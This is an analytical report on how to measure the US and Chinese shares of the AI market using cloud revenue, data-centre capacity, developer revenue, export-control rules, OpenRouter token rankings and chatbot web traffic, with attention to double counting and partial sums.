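Synergy reports market shares by company, so the analyst has to add them up by country. The American companies that Haranas lists total about 79%, including SpaceX at 3% and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce at 2% each. The Chinese companies total about 10%, with Alibaba at 4% and Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei and Tencent at around 1% each. Rounding errors can add up across so many small shares. If each Chinese company's figure is off by up to half a percentage point, their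 total could be anywhere from 6.5% to 13.5%.

Rounding also hides changes in share. Alibaba's rounded share is 4% in both years, but its cloud revenue grew 45% while the market grew 55%, so its unrounded share probably fell slightly. Published sums also need checking, since CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 67% of the second-quarter market, but the shares it lists for them (28%, 20% and 15%) add up to 63%.

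Company accounts are a weaker source for China than for the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centres doesn't file the annual report that US regulators require of American listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, isn't among the Chinese companies on Synergy's list, either because its cloud business is too small or because Synergy can't get enough data on it.

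### Why a cloud share is not an AI share

People often use these figures as evidence about AI, although most of the cloud market isn't AI. Feldgoise and colleagues, for example, say that America has a formidable grip on AI infrastructure, partly because Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than half of the cloud market. They are probably right about America's grip, given who owns the chips.

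Synergy's growth figures imply that generative AI services earned at most 48% of cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026, as long as other cloud services didn't shrink. Quarterly revenue had grown from $100 billion to $143 billion in a year, and cloud services specifically for generative AI had grown by 165%. If those services caused all $43 billion of the growth, they earned $26 billion a year earlier ($43 billion divided by 1.65) and $69 billion in the latest quarter. If other services grew by 20%, the AI share was only about 29%.

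The proportion of cloud revenue that comes from AI could differ a lot between companies. Amazon has been renting out ordinary servers for about 20 years, while CoreWeave rents out little except AI chips. Amazon's 26% share of cloud revenue is 13 times CoreWeave's 2%, but its share of AI computing sold to customers could easily be a smaller multiple of CoreWeave's.

Cloud revenue also leaves out the computing that companies do for themselves. Meta is one of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI chips, but it isn't on Synergy's list because it uses its chips mostly for its own products. When Google answers a search with an AI summary, nobody pays Google Cloud. The $7.1 billion that Alibaba reported is external revenue, which excludes sales to its own shopping sites. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers adds nothing to cloud revenue either. TechTarget's *The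 big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the cloud handled 36% of all computing workloads in 2025 and that companies' own premises handled an equal share. The proportion for AI workloads alone may differ.

Reported cloud revenue can include hardware sales. Google now sells complete TPU systems to customers, and Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent*, reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter. Synergy may exclude them, which would help explain why its share for Google is lower than the reported revenue implies. Anyone who takes cloud revenue from Google's accounts and then adds a separate count of chip sales would count those TPUs twice.

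### Whose cloud, and whose customers

A cloud company's worldwide revenue doesn't show where its customers are. Synergy also divides the market by country, and the United States had 44% by that measure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. American companies had about 79% of the market.

The two figures give a rough minimum for American companies' share of the foreign market. Even if these companies had the entire US market, it would account for only 44 of their 79 percentage points. At least 35 points must come from the 56% of the market outside the United States, so American companies have at least 62% of the foreign market. That market includes China, where domestic companies dominate, so the American share of the foreign market outside China is higher.

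Dividing revenue by country is also difficult because a multinational can sign a contract in one country, run its software in another and have users in many others. Synergy found that the fastest-growing European markets were Ireland, Norway, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, small countries that host many data centres or corporate headquarters. Their growth may have more to do with where servers and invoices are located than with how much people there use the cloud.

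### Count cloud regions to measure reach

Cloud companies publish lists of their regions, and usually of the machines customers can rent in each, so an analyst can count regions without estimating revenue. A region's location matters to customers who must by law keep data in the country, or whose software has to respond quickly.

The best-known count is by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Of the 132 cloud regions where they found AI chips, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. By this measure, China has 30% of the world's AI cloud, three times its share of cloud revenue and about six times its share of chips by owner.

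The gap arises because counting regions treats one with ten AI chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. If one company has a single region with 100,000 chips and its rival has ten regions with ten chips each, the rival has ten times as many regions but a thousandth of the chips.

US export controls are a reason to think that Chinese companies' foreign regions are closer to the small end. A company needs a US licence to ship advanced American AI chips to any buyer headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore or Frankfurt. This makes it hard for a Chinese cloud company to fill a foreign region with Nvidia's best chips, even though it can open one fairly easily. The licence requirement predates January 2025, and the Commerce Department repeated it in June 2026, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered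 entities* (2026).

Chinese companies have kept expanding abroad. Alibaba said in September 2025 that it would open its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. If these added three cloud regions with AI chips, the Chinese count of such regions would rise from 39 to 42 as soon as they opened, even if no one used them.

The Oxford count is more reliable for identifying countries with no AI regions. It lists 33 countries that have them, which leaves roughly 160 without. In an earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the same three researchers grouped countries by what their cloud regions could do. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the groups: a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" whose hardware is mainly suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with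 no meaningful AI computing capacity.

A survey of public clouds can't quite support that description of the desert. A country with no AI region may still have chips in data centres run by a university, a ministry, a private company or a smaller cloud company that the survey left out. People in the desert can also use AI that runs in other countries, so region counts measure only where AI computing is for sale.

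Electrical capacity is a better measure of size than a count of regions. Everlyn and colleagues mapped data centres building by building and put the United States at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, China at more than 24, the rest of Asia and the Pacific at about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 14, and Latin America at about 2. That gives the United States half of the total and China 22%. The United States also has about 28 times the capacity of Latin America, a gap that a count of regions would not show. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, and they are uncertain, especially for China, where published estimates of capacity differ by a factor of 15.

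### Add up what model developers earn

Another method compares the revenue of model developers instead of cloud companies, which excludes most spending on non-AI computing, such as payroll databases. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do combined. The Chinese firms therefore earn about 9% of the eight companies' total AI revenue, or $10 of every $110. The comparison leaves out Google and every other American developer, so China's share of all developers' revenue is probably lower.

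Epoch AI counts five kinds of Chinese AI revenue: consumer apps, access to models, projects for companies and governments, licensing fees, and indirect earnings through cloud services and advertising. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese developers earn mainly from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing, while developers elsewhere rely on subscriptions and charges for model access. An analyst who counted only subscriptions and model access would therefore miss much of what Chinese firms earn. But counting indirect earnings requires guesswork, because the analyst has to decide how much of an advertising sale to credit to AI.

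The 10% figure is very useful to an investor assessing Chinese AI companies, but it understates how much people use the companies' models, because many are cheap or free to download.

The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic record revenue differently when customers buy their models through cloud platforms. OpenAI records only the part that the cloud company passes on to it, while Anthropic records the full price, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. If a customer spends a dollar and the cloud company passes on 70 cents, OpenAI's revenue rises by 70 cents and Anthropic's by a dollar. Anyone who compares the two companies, or compares their combined revenue with China's, should first put both figures on the same basis.

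### Follow one dollar through three companies

The worst mistakes come from adding revenue across layers. Suppose a user in Indonesia pays a Chinese model developer a dollar. The developer pays 60 cents of it to an American cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays 30 cents to an American chip maker.

| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model developer | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
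| American cloud company | $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| American chip maker | $0.30 | nothing | $0.30 |
| Total | $1.90 | | $1.00 |

An analyst who adds up the three companies' revenue will report an AI market of $1.90, although the user spent only $1.00. Adding up revenue also distorts national shares, giving China 53% of the total ($1.00 of $1.90) although it has 40% of what the companies keep. China's share should be 100% if the analyst is measuring whose model the user chose.

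There are two sound ways to avoid this double counting. One is to count only what final customers pay, and credit it to whichever company the question is about. The other is to count what each company keeps after paying its suppliers, which economists call value added. (The table stops at the chip maker for simplicity, but some of its 30 cents would go to a factory in Taiwan.) The newsletter Exponential View has tried to remove double counting for the whole generative AI industry. Its estimate, which Epoch AI cites, was about $175 billion a year as of June 2026.

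The split in the table is invented, but the actual payments between layers are large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and much of that becomes revenue for cloud companies. Synergy also lists Anthropic, with 2% of the market, and OpenAI as cloud providers. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* already named OpenAI among the fastest-growing providers at the end of 2025. If Synergy counts both what customers pay Anthropic for its models and what Anthropic pays Amazon to run them, its $168 billion figure includes some dollars twice.

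Adding a quarter's chip sales to its cloud revenue not only counts the same money twice but also combines two different periods. A cloud company buys its chips before it can rent them out and earns the money back over several years, so the chip maker recorded its 30 cents long before the user in Indonesia paid anyone. In a boom, a quarter's chip sales therefore reflect the use that cloud companies expect later.

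### When Chinese companies rent chips abroad

The Chinese developer in the example rents from a foreign cloud, as many real ones do. Until November 2026, US rules allowed this even for chips the developer couldn't legally buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model, drew attention to them.

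Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that couldn't account for about 50,000 of its Nvidia chips, shows how much a country's count can depend on the rule used. It sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The chips that Nvidia did find there count towards the countries where the data centres are if the rule is location, towards Singapore if it is ownership, and largely towards China if it is use. If someone diverted the missing chips to China, as investigators suspect, those count towards China by location as well.

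American and Singaporean authorities have investigated the company. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and in November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that month that Nvidia was holding its overseas cloud partners to a quota of 51% non-Chinese. If the quota applies to computing capacity, a partner could meet it and still use almost half of its chips to serve Chinese companies.

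The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, puts the computing power available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e, including 1 million in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million in foreign clouds. The 3.6 million outside foreign clouds in 2026 is about twice the total for the end of 2025, which includes the median estimate of smuggled chips. Huawei's 2026 output would cover about half of the increase, and imports, smuggling and other Chinese chip designers could plausibly supply the rest.

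If these estimates are right, China has 3.6 million H100e counted by location and 4.6 million counted by user. Counting by user instead of location therefore raises China's share by 28%, whatever the world total is. Epoch AI's location figure of about 10% would become about 13%. By location, the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China 10%, leaving 18% for other countries. If all the rented chips are in those other countries, Chinese companies are using about a sixth of the AI computing power there.

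The November 2026 rule targets these rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says it aims to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries, even if they are registered elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

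"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator should not be able to avoid the threshold by listing one large cluster as several smaller ones. But a Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It could work well for inference, because each request can run separately. The rule may therefore reduce Chinese training abroad more than Chinese use of AI.

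None of this moves any chips, so when a Malaysian data centre drops its Chinese customers, Malaysia's share by location stays the same while China's share by user falls. Later, the two measures could even move in opposite directions. Suppose Chinese companies lose all 1 million H100e of rented capacity and replace 300,000 of it with extra chips at home. The computing power they can use falls from 4.6 million to 3.9 million H100e, but the amount located in China rises from 3.6 million to 3.9 million. Someone who looked only at location would wrongly conclude that the rule had backfired.

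The rule could eventually produce better data, because foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users. US officials, at least, could use those records to measure rentals directly.

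## Count tokens on routing platforms

Cloud revenue shows which companies rent out computing, but not whose models run on it. Token counts can show whose models are used, because every request goes to a particular model. Most AI companies publish token totals only occasionally, if at all. OpenRouter, the routing platform from the Brazilian example, publishes a ranking of models by tokens that it updates daily. News outlets often cite it as proof that China is ahead. The ranking is useful, but it covers only one platform, and some outlets add up its figures incorrectly.

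### What OpenRouter records

OpenRouter logs the time of each request, the model, the inference provider that ran it, and the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ranking adds prompt and answer tokens together, lists variants of a model (such as a free version) separately, and leaves out requests that customers keep private.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens from these logs, mostly from the year to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenRouter. They never saw the text of the requests. They had to choose one attribution rule for users and another for models.

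The team assigned users to countries by billing address because internet addresses are often imprecise or anonymised. If a start-up in Lagos pays through a parent company in Delaware, its tokens count as American. If a multinational has one account, the tokens from all its offices count towards one country. By this measure, more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States, and Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% over the period.

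The study assigns each model to the place where its developer is based, and counts Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese. Including them probably makes little difference to the totals, because the major developers in the Chinese group (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes Qwen) are all from the mainland. Other classification choices matter more. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks OpenRouter's data, lists TNG Tech as a Chinese lab, although it is a German company that builds on DeepSeek's weights. TNG's models had 1.13 trillion tokens in the 2025 study, nearly as many as those of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

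### From 1.2% to a 30-week lead

| Period | Chinese models' share of OpenRouter tokens | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | Open-weight models, lowest week |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% | Open-weight models, average of weekly shares |
| Second half of 2025 | Nearly 30% | Open-weight models, highest weeks |
| August 2026 | Over 60% | All Chinese models |
| 7–13 September 2026 | At least 48% | Chinese models in the top nine |
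| 5–11 October 2026 | At least 50% | Chinese models in the top nine |
| 16–22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Chinese models in the top nine |

The August figure comes from *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), an opinion piece that puts the US share at about 30%, down from about 70% a year earlier. The last three rows of the table are minimums, so the drop from 60% to 48% doesn't mean that Chinese models lost share in September.

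The 13% average also needs care because it gives a quiet week in 2024 the same weight as a busy one in late 2025. In the study, models from the five largest Chinese developers of open-weight models processed a combined 23.3 trillion tokens. OpenRouter now puts its total for nearly the same twelve months at 127 trillion, so those developers' share would be about 18%.

*How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models were ahead of American ones in the first two weeks of March 2026. They must then have fallen behind again, since the 30-week lead that news outlets reported in November began in the week that ended on 3 May.

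OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), a study of 3.13 quadrillion tokens, attributes much of the change to AI agents, programs that work through a task by calling a model many times. In January and February, only a few labs had models good enough for agents. Later in the year, open-weight models caught up, at much lower prices.

US companies also shifted toward Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese models handled about 60% of US companies' tokens on the platform in July. It also gives an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. Minevich reports a "record" 58% for mid-July, which conflicts with the 63% from two weeks before, so the figures must use different definitions of a US company or a Chinese model.

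All three figures describe US companies' use of OpenRouter, which may be a small part of the AI they buy. Still, two large companies, DoorDash and Airbnb, have adopted Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

### The models below ninth place

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the top nine models were Chinese, with 111.16 trillion tokens, and three were American, with 19.21 trillion. It is tempting to compare those two numbers directly:

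111.16 ÷ (111.16 + 19.21) = 85%

That would give China 85% and the United States 15%, but the calculation leaves out every model below ninth place. Those models accounted for about 80 trillion tokens, four times as many as the three American models on the list.

| Models | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the top nine | Share of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese models | 111.16 | 85% | 53% |
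| Three American models | 19.21 | 15% | 9% |
| All other models | 79.63 | Left out | 38% |

Chinese models had at least 53% of the platform's tokens, and American models had at least 9%. The other 38% could belong to models from any country, so China's share could be as high as 91% and the United States' as high as 47%.

China's lead that week holds even if every unassigned token went to an American model, but this isn't true of every week in the run. For 7–13 September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Chinese models 61.2 trillion tokens and American models 21.8 trillion, out of 127 trillion. That leaves 44 trillion unassigned. If all of those went to American models, the United States would have led by 65.8 trillion to 61.2 trillion. This is unlikely, but the figures don't rule it out.

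The September report doesn't mention that its figures cover only the top nine models, so a reader could easily mistake them for complete national totals. In OpenRouter's ranking for the previous week, seven of the top nine models were Chinese, and their tokens add up to 56.7 trillion. Yicai Global's growth rate of 7.9% implies the same total for "Chinese models" that week. That total leaves out the 2.35 trillion tokens of the tenth-place model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which was also Chinese.

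*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu 2026), a Global Times report, presents OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens for 5–11 October as the worldwide total for AI models, and partial sums of 86.74 trillion and 18.97 trillion as the totals for China and the United States. It also reports that Chinese models' tokens grew 51% in a week, a gain of about 29 trillion. But the whole platform gained only 6 trillion, so all other models together would have had to lose 23 trillion. It is much more likely that some Chinese models rose into the top nine and the sum began to include their existing traffic.

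A top-nine list is also likely to undercount companies that sell many models, because a developer can have a lot of traffic in total without any of its models reaching the top nine. In the November list, a single DeepSeek model had 65 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the platform's total. Customers of American developers spread their requests across more models. Databricks, a data company that runs its own gateway for large businesses, lists six recent models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, not counting older ones.

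Other figures from OpenRouter help narrow the range. Open-weight models had 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November and 78% two weeks later, so closed-weight models had 22% to 27%. If nearly all closed-weight models were American, and American open-weight models added a few points, the US share was between a quarter and a third and China's was about two-thirds to three-quarters. This is a guess about the unassigned tokens, but it fits Minevich's figures for the summer better than 85–15 or 53–9.

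A simpler remedy is to count tokens by developer instead of by model. OpenRouter's chart of developers should leave fewer tokens unassigned, because each listed developer's total includes all its models. The chart still groups smaller developers as "Others", and CodeSOTA warns that a developer who drops out of the chart shows up as zero for that week.

Even the platform's total is uncertain by several per cent. Yicai Global's figures imply 194 trillion tokens for the week of 9 November, while OpenRouter's study gives 182 trillion. Private requests can't explain the gap, because the public ranking behind Yicai's figures excludes them, so its total should be the lower one. If the total for 16–22 November were too high by the same proportion, China's minimum would be 56% instead of 53%.

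### Why tokens are not use

A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so an agent sends it the whole history of the task at every step: the instructions, the files and the results so far. The tokens the model reads therefore add up quickly:

tokens read = n × S + a × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Here n is the number of steps, S is the number of tokens in the starting material, and a is the number of tokens each step adds. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each of 100 steps. The model reads 5.45 million tokens in total, although the finished history is only about 105,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps to 200 raises the total to 20.9 million, nearly four times as many.

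On OpenRouter in October 2026, the average request from an agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens. In November, agents sent 79% of all tokens but made only 21% of the requests. If agents mostly use one country's models and people mostly use another's, the first country could have up to about 25 times as many tokens for the same number of requests.

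OpenRouter has to guess which customers are agents. It scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, on seven signs, such as how often the software uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) points out that the label doesn't establish who is behind a key, and that a person may be closely supervising an "agent".

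Agents account for most of the platform's growth. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, a 46-fold increase. Applying each month's agent share to these totals gives growth of nearly 200-fold for agents' tokens and about 12-fold for all other tokens. Total token growth would therefore be a poor guide to growth in the number of people using AI.

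Providers charge much less for most of the tokens that agents reread, because they keep the processed history in a cache and the model doesn't have to work through it again. On OpenRouter an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. In the week of 9 November, agent requests cost an average of 12 cents per million tokens, and people's requests cost 41 cents. An average agent request uses 25 times as many tokens as a person's, but at those prices it costs only about 7 times as much (about 1 cent, compared with about a seventh of a cent).

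Free offers inflate the count too. In the 2025 study, Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of coding models because it had given its model away for part of the period. In OpenRouter's ranking for early September 2026, two of the top nine entries were free versions, one from the Chinese developer MiniMax (5.02 trillion tokens) and one from Nvidia (3.64 trillion). Removing both would cut the Chinese total by 9% and the American total by 22%, so free offers don't always raise China's share. Very low prices can have a similar effect. Minevich reports that Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo models by up to 99% in May, and that one of them was the most used model on OpenRouter in July.

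Tokens aren't a standard unit of text either. Each developer's software splits words differently, and some models write much longer answers than others. OpenRouter also counts the tokens a model produces while reasoning, so a model that reasons at length adds more tokens to the count than one that gives the same answer straight away.

### Set tokens against spending

Closed-weight models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026 but nearly three-quarters of the spending. Those shares imply that customers paid roughly nine times as much per token for closed-weight models as for open-weight ones.

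The contrast between tokens and spending is sharper for individual developers. Minevich credits Anthropic with about 12% of tokens and roughly half of spending in the summer. Writing software is the largest category of spending on the platform. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that category in November, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%. The article appeared on a Chinese state website and otherwise celebrates the Chinese lead in tokens, so 陈 had little reason to exaggerate the American position.

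Spending is also an imperfect measure. Between early January and late November, the average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88 cents to 14 cents, mostly because customers changed which models they used and how. A company that moves a job from an expensive American model to a cheap Chinese one reduces total spending even if the job gets done just as well. The spending share then understates how much work the Chinese model does, while the token share may overstate it. The number of requests would be a useful third measure, since it doesn't depend on price or length, but OpenRouter ranks models by tokens.

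As with the Brazilian firm's request, money spent on a Chinese model may also go to an American inference provider instead of to China.

The split between open and closed models also doesn't match the split between Chinese and American ones. In the 2025 study, open-weight models from outside China averaged 13.7% of weekly tokens, slightly more than Chinese ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the three American models in the November top nine, has public weights. According to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, Meta released a closed model in October 2026 and published the weights of a different model three days later. Some Chinese models are closed. The three groups in the 2025 study (Chinese open-weight, other open-weight and non-Chinese closed) add up to about 97%, and closed Chinese models may make up part of the rest. So the 78% share for open-weight models in late November includes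 non-Chinese models, although most of it was probably Chinese.

### Estimate the coverage

OpenRouter records only the requests that pass through it. Yicai Global warns that OpenRouter's figures exclude developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, companies' own servers and consumer apps, and "cannot be directly equated with global market share". An analyst can see how much this matters by comparing OpenRouter's volume with the traffic that large developers report for their own services.

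Google has the most recent figure. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. At that rate, it would handle about 323 trillion a week. OpenRouter processed 172 trillion in the week of 5–11 October, a little over half as many.

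OpenRouter's and Google's figures both cover requests from software, so Google's figure is a better match than one that included the Gemini app or the AI summaries in its search results. Both are also from about the same date, which matters because OpenRouter's volume nearly doubled in two months. Dividing OpenRouter's 250 trillion for late November by Google's October figure would give 77% instead of 53%. It's less clear whether Google counts cached tokens in the same way as OpenRouter. When an OpenRouter customer uses a Gemini model, the tokens probably appear in both totals, though no Google model was in OpenRouter's top nine in November.

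The available comparison between OpenRouter and OpenAI is a year old. In December 2025, a16z put OpenRouter at over 1 trillion tokens a day and OpenAI's whole API at about 8.6 trillion, or about 60 trillion a week. OpenAI's volume has surely grown since. Anthropic and Microsoft don't seem to have published comparable figures for late 2026.

| What the total includes | OpenRouter's coverage in early October 2026 |
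|---|---|
| OpenRouter and Google's API | 35% |
| The same, plus OpenAI's API at its volume of late 2025 | 31% |
| The same, but with OpenAI's API as large as Google's | 21% |

The last row is an assumption. All three percentages overstate OpenRouter's share of world AI use because the totals leave out Anthropic's own API, the cloud platforms, every consumer chatbot, models on companies' own servers and the tokens that Chinese firms serve in China.

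Adding Google's API traffic alone reverses the result. In the October week, Chinese models processed between 87 trillion and 153 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, depending on how many of the unassigned tokens were theirs. That is 18% to 31% of the 495 trillion tokens that OpenRouter and Google's API handled together, and the United States has at least 69%. This isn't a fair estimate of the world market either, because it adds an American company's first-party traffic and no Chinese company's. But it shows that OpenRouter's data isn't enough to determine which country's models process more of the world's tokens.

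Coverage is much lower when measured in dollars. At 14 cents per million tokens, the 250 trillion tokens of late November would have cost customers about $35 million for the week, and less if some were free. Anthropic was spending more than 20 times as much a week on computing alone, judging by the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI reports for the third quarter.

### Who chooses a router

Routers are most useful to people who want to compare models, switch between them or find the cheapest provider of an open-weight model. A company that has settled on one developer's models has little reason to use a router. OpenRouter's customers are therefore probably more sensitive to price than AI customers in general, and more willing to use a Chinese model. They can also use Chinese models on American servers without opening an account with a Chinese company.

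Menlo Ventures' *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026) counts more than 8 million developers and describes them as running everything from a $5 side project to a trillion-dollar business. Menlo, an investor in OpenRouter, doesn't break down the tokens by customer size. In the 2025 study, 83% of tokens were in English and 5% in simplified Chinese, so we can learn very little from OpenRouter about what people inside China use.

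Routing platforms undercount the use of open-weight models. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines, where routing platforms can't count their tokens. Small open-weight models, including Chinese ones, could therefore be gaining users while their share on OpenRouter falls.

The best way to judge these biases is to look at another router with different customers. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, divides routing services into token marketplaces like OpenRouter, public gateways like Vercel's, and gateways that large companies run inside their own networks. Vercel hosts websites and apps, and its gateway mostly carries requests from finished products.

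| Vercel's gateway, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

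Vercel's "open-weight" share counts only four developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), all of them Chinese, so this open-weight share, unlike most, is a minimum for China. The United States had at least 53% of tokens in July, with Anthropic at 29.8%, OpenAI at 12.8% and Google at 10.7%. American models therefore led on Vercel that month, since Chinese models had at most 47%, but Chinese models led on OpenRouter that summer with over 60% of tokens.

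By August, Chinese models had a majority of tokens on Vercel too, provided that its definition of open-weight hadn't changed. So the Chinese lead in tokens isn't limited to OpenRouter's customers, although it appeared there first. Vercel's August shares imply that customers paid about eight times as much for other developers' tokens as for those of the four Chinese developers, close to the ninefold gap on OpenRouter. However, Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its figures don't reflect any discounts.

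A small number of customers can account for a large share of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers were running an open-weight model in June, when such models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens. The two figures may not cover exactly the same customers, but they suggest that a minority of heavy users produced most of the traffic.

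Vercel's token shares leave out video, because Vercel counts video by the number of clips. In July Chinese developers, led by ByteDance with its Seedance model, collected about 70% of what Vercel's customers spent on generating video.

Other samples give different shares. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, put OpenAI at 55.3% in September 2025, Google at 13.1% and Anthropic at 7.3%. All other developers, including Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies, had 24.3% combined, so the Chinese share was lower than that.

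Databricks' gateway could eventually be the best check on the other two, because thousands of large companies use it. But its definitions differ from Vercel's. Databricks counts American models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as open-weight, so its open-weight share is not a minimum for China's share. Its comparison of open and closed models covers only models that it hosts, while its shares by developer also include requests that it passes on to other companies. Multiplying the two to get a Chinese share would therefore combine different sets of traffic.

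## Estimate users from web traffic, apps and devices

Software agents send most of the tokens on routing platforms, so researchers can learn little from token counts about the billion or so people who use chatbots for everyday tasks. They count those people using data from web browsers, app stores and operating systems. By these measures, American services received about 93% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, although only about 7% of the world's AI users live in the United States.

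### Visits to chatbot websites

The most detailed public count comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation. For each of 135 countries, the paper adds up monthly visits to seven American services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Claude, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI) and 13 Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Kimi, Doubao and Qwen. Each service had to come from a major company, attract more than a million visits a month and have a model in the top 100 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The paper uses web traffic estimates from the company Similarweb, which bases them on a sample of devices worldwide.

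Total monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. American services received more than 97% of visits in 2024. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and monthly visits to Chinese services jumped from 136 million in December to 763 million in February. Their share of the total rose from 3% to 13%, then fell to about 6% by August.

Visits to Chinese services fell from 763 million in February to about 500 million (6% of 8.2 billion). Even if Chinese services had kept all 763 million visits, their share would have fallen to about 9% because American services were growing fast. American growth therefore explains more than half of the decline in the Chinese share.

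In the first eight months of 2025, Chinese services had more than 20% of visits in 11 countries and more than 10% in 30. The 11 include Yemen, where the Chinese share rose from 5.1% in 2024 to 35.3%, and almost certainly China. The Chinese share rose most in Russia and in countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America. In the United States it rose from 0.4% to 4.4%.

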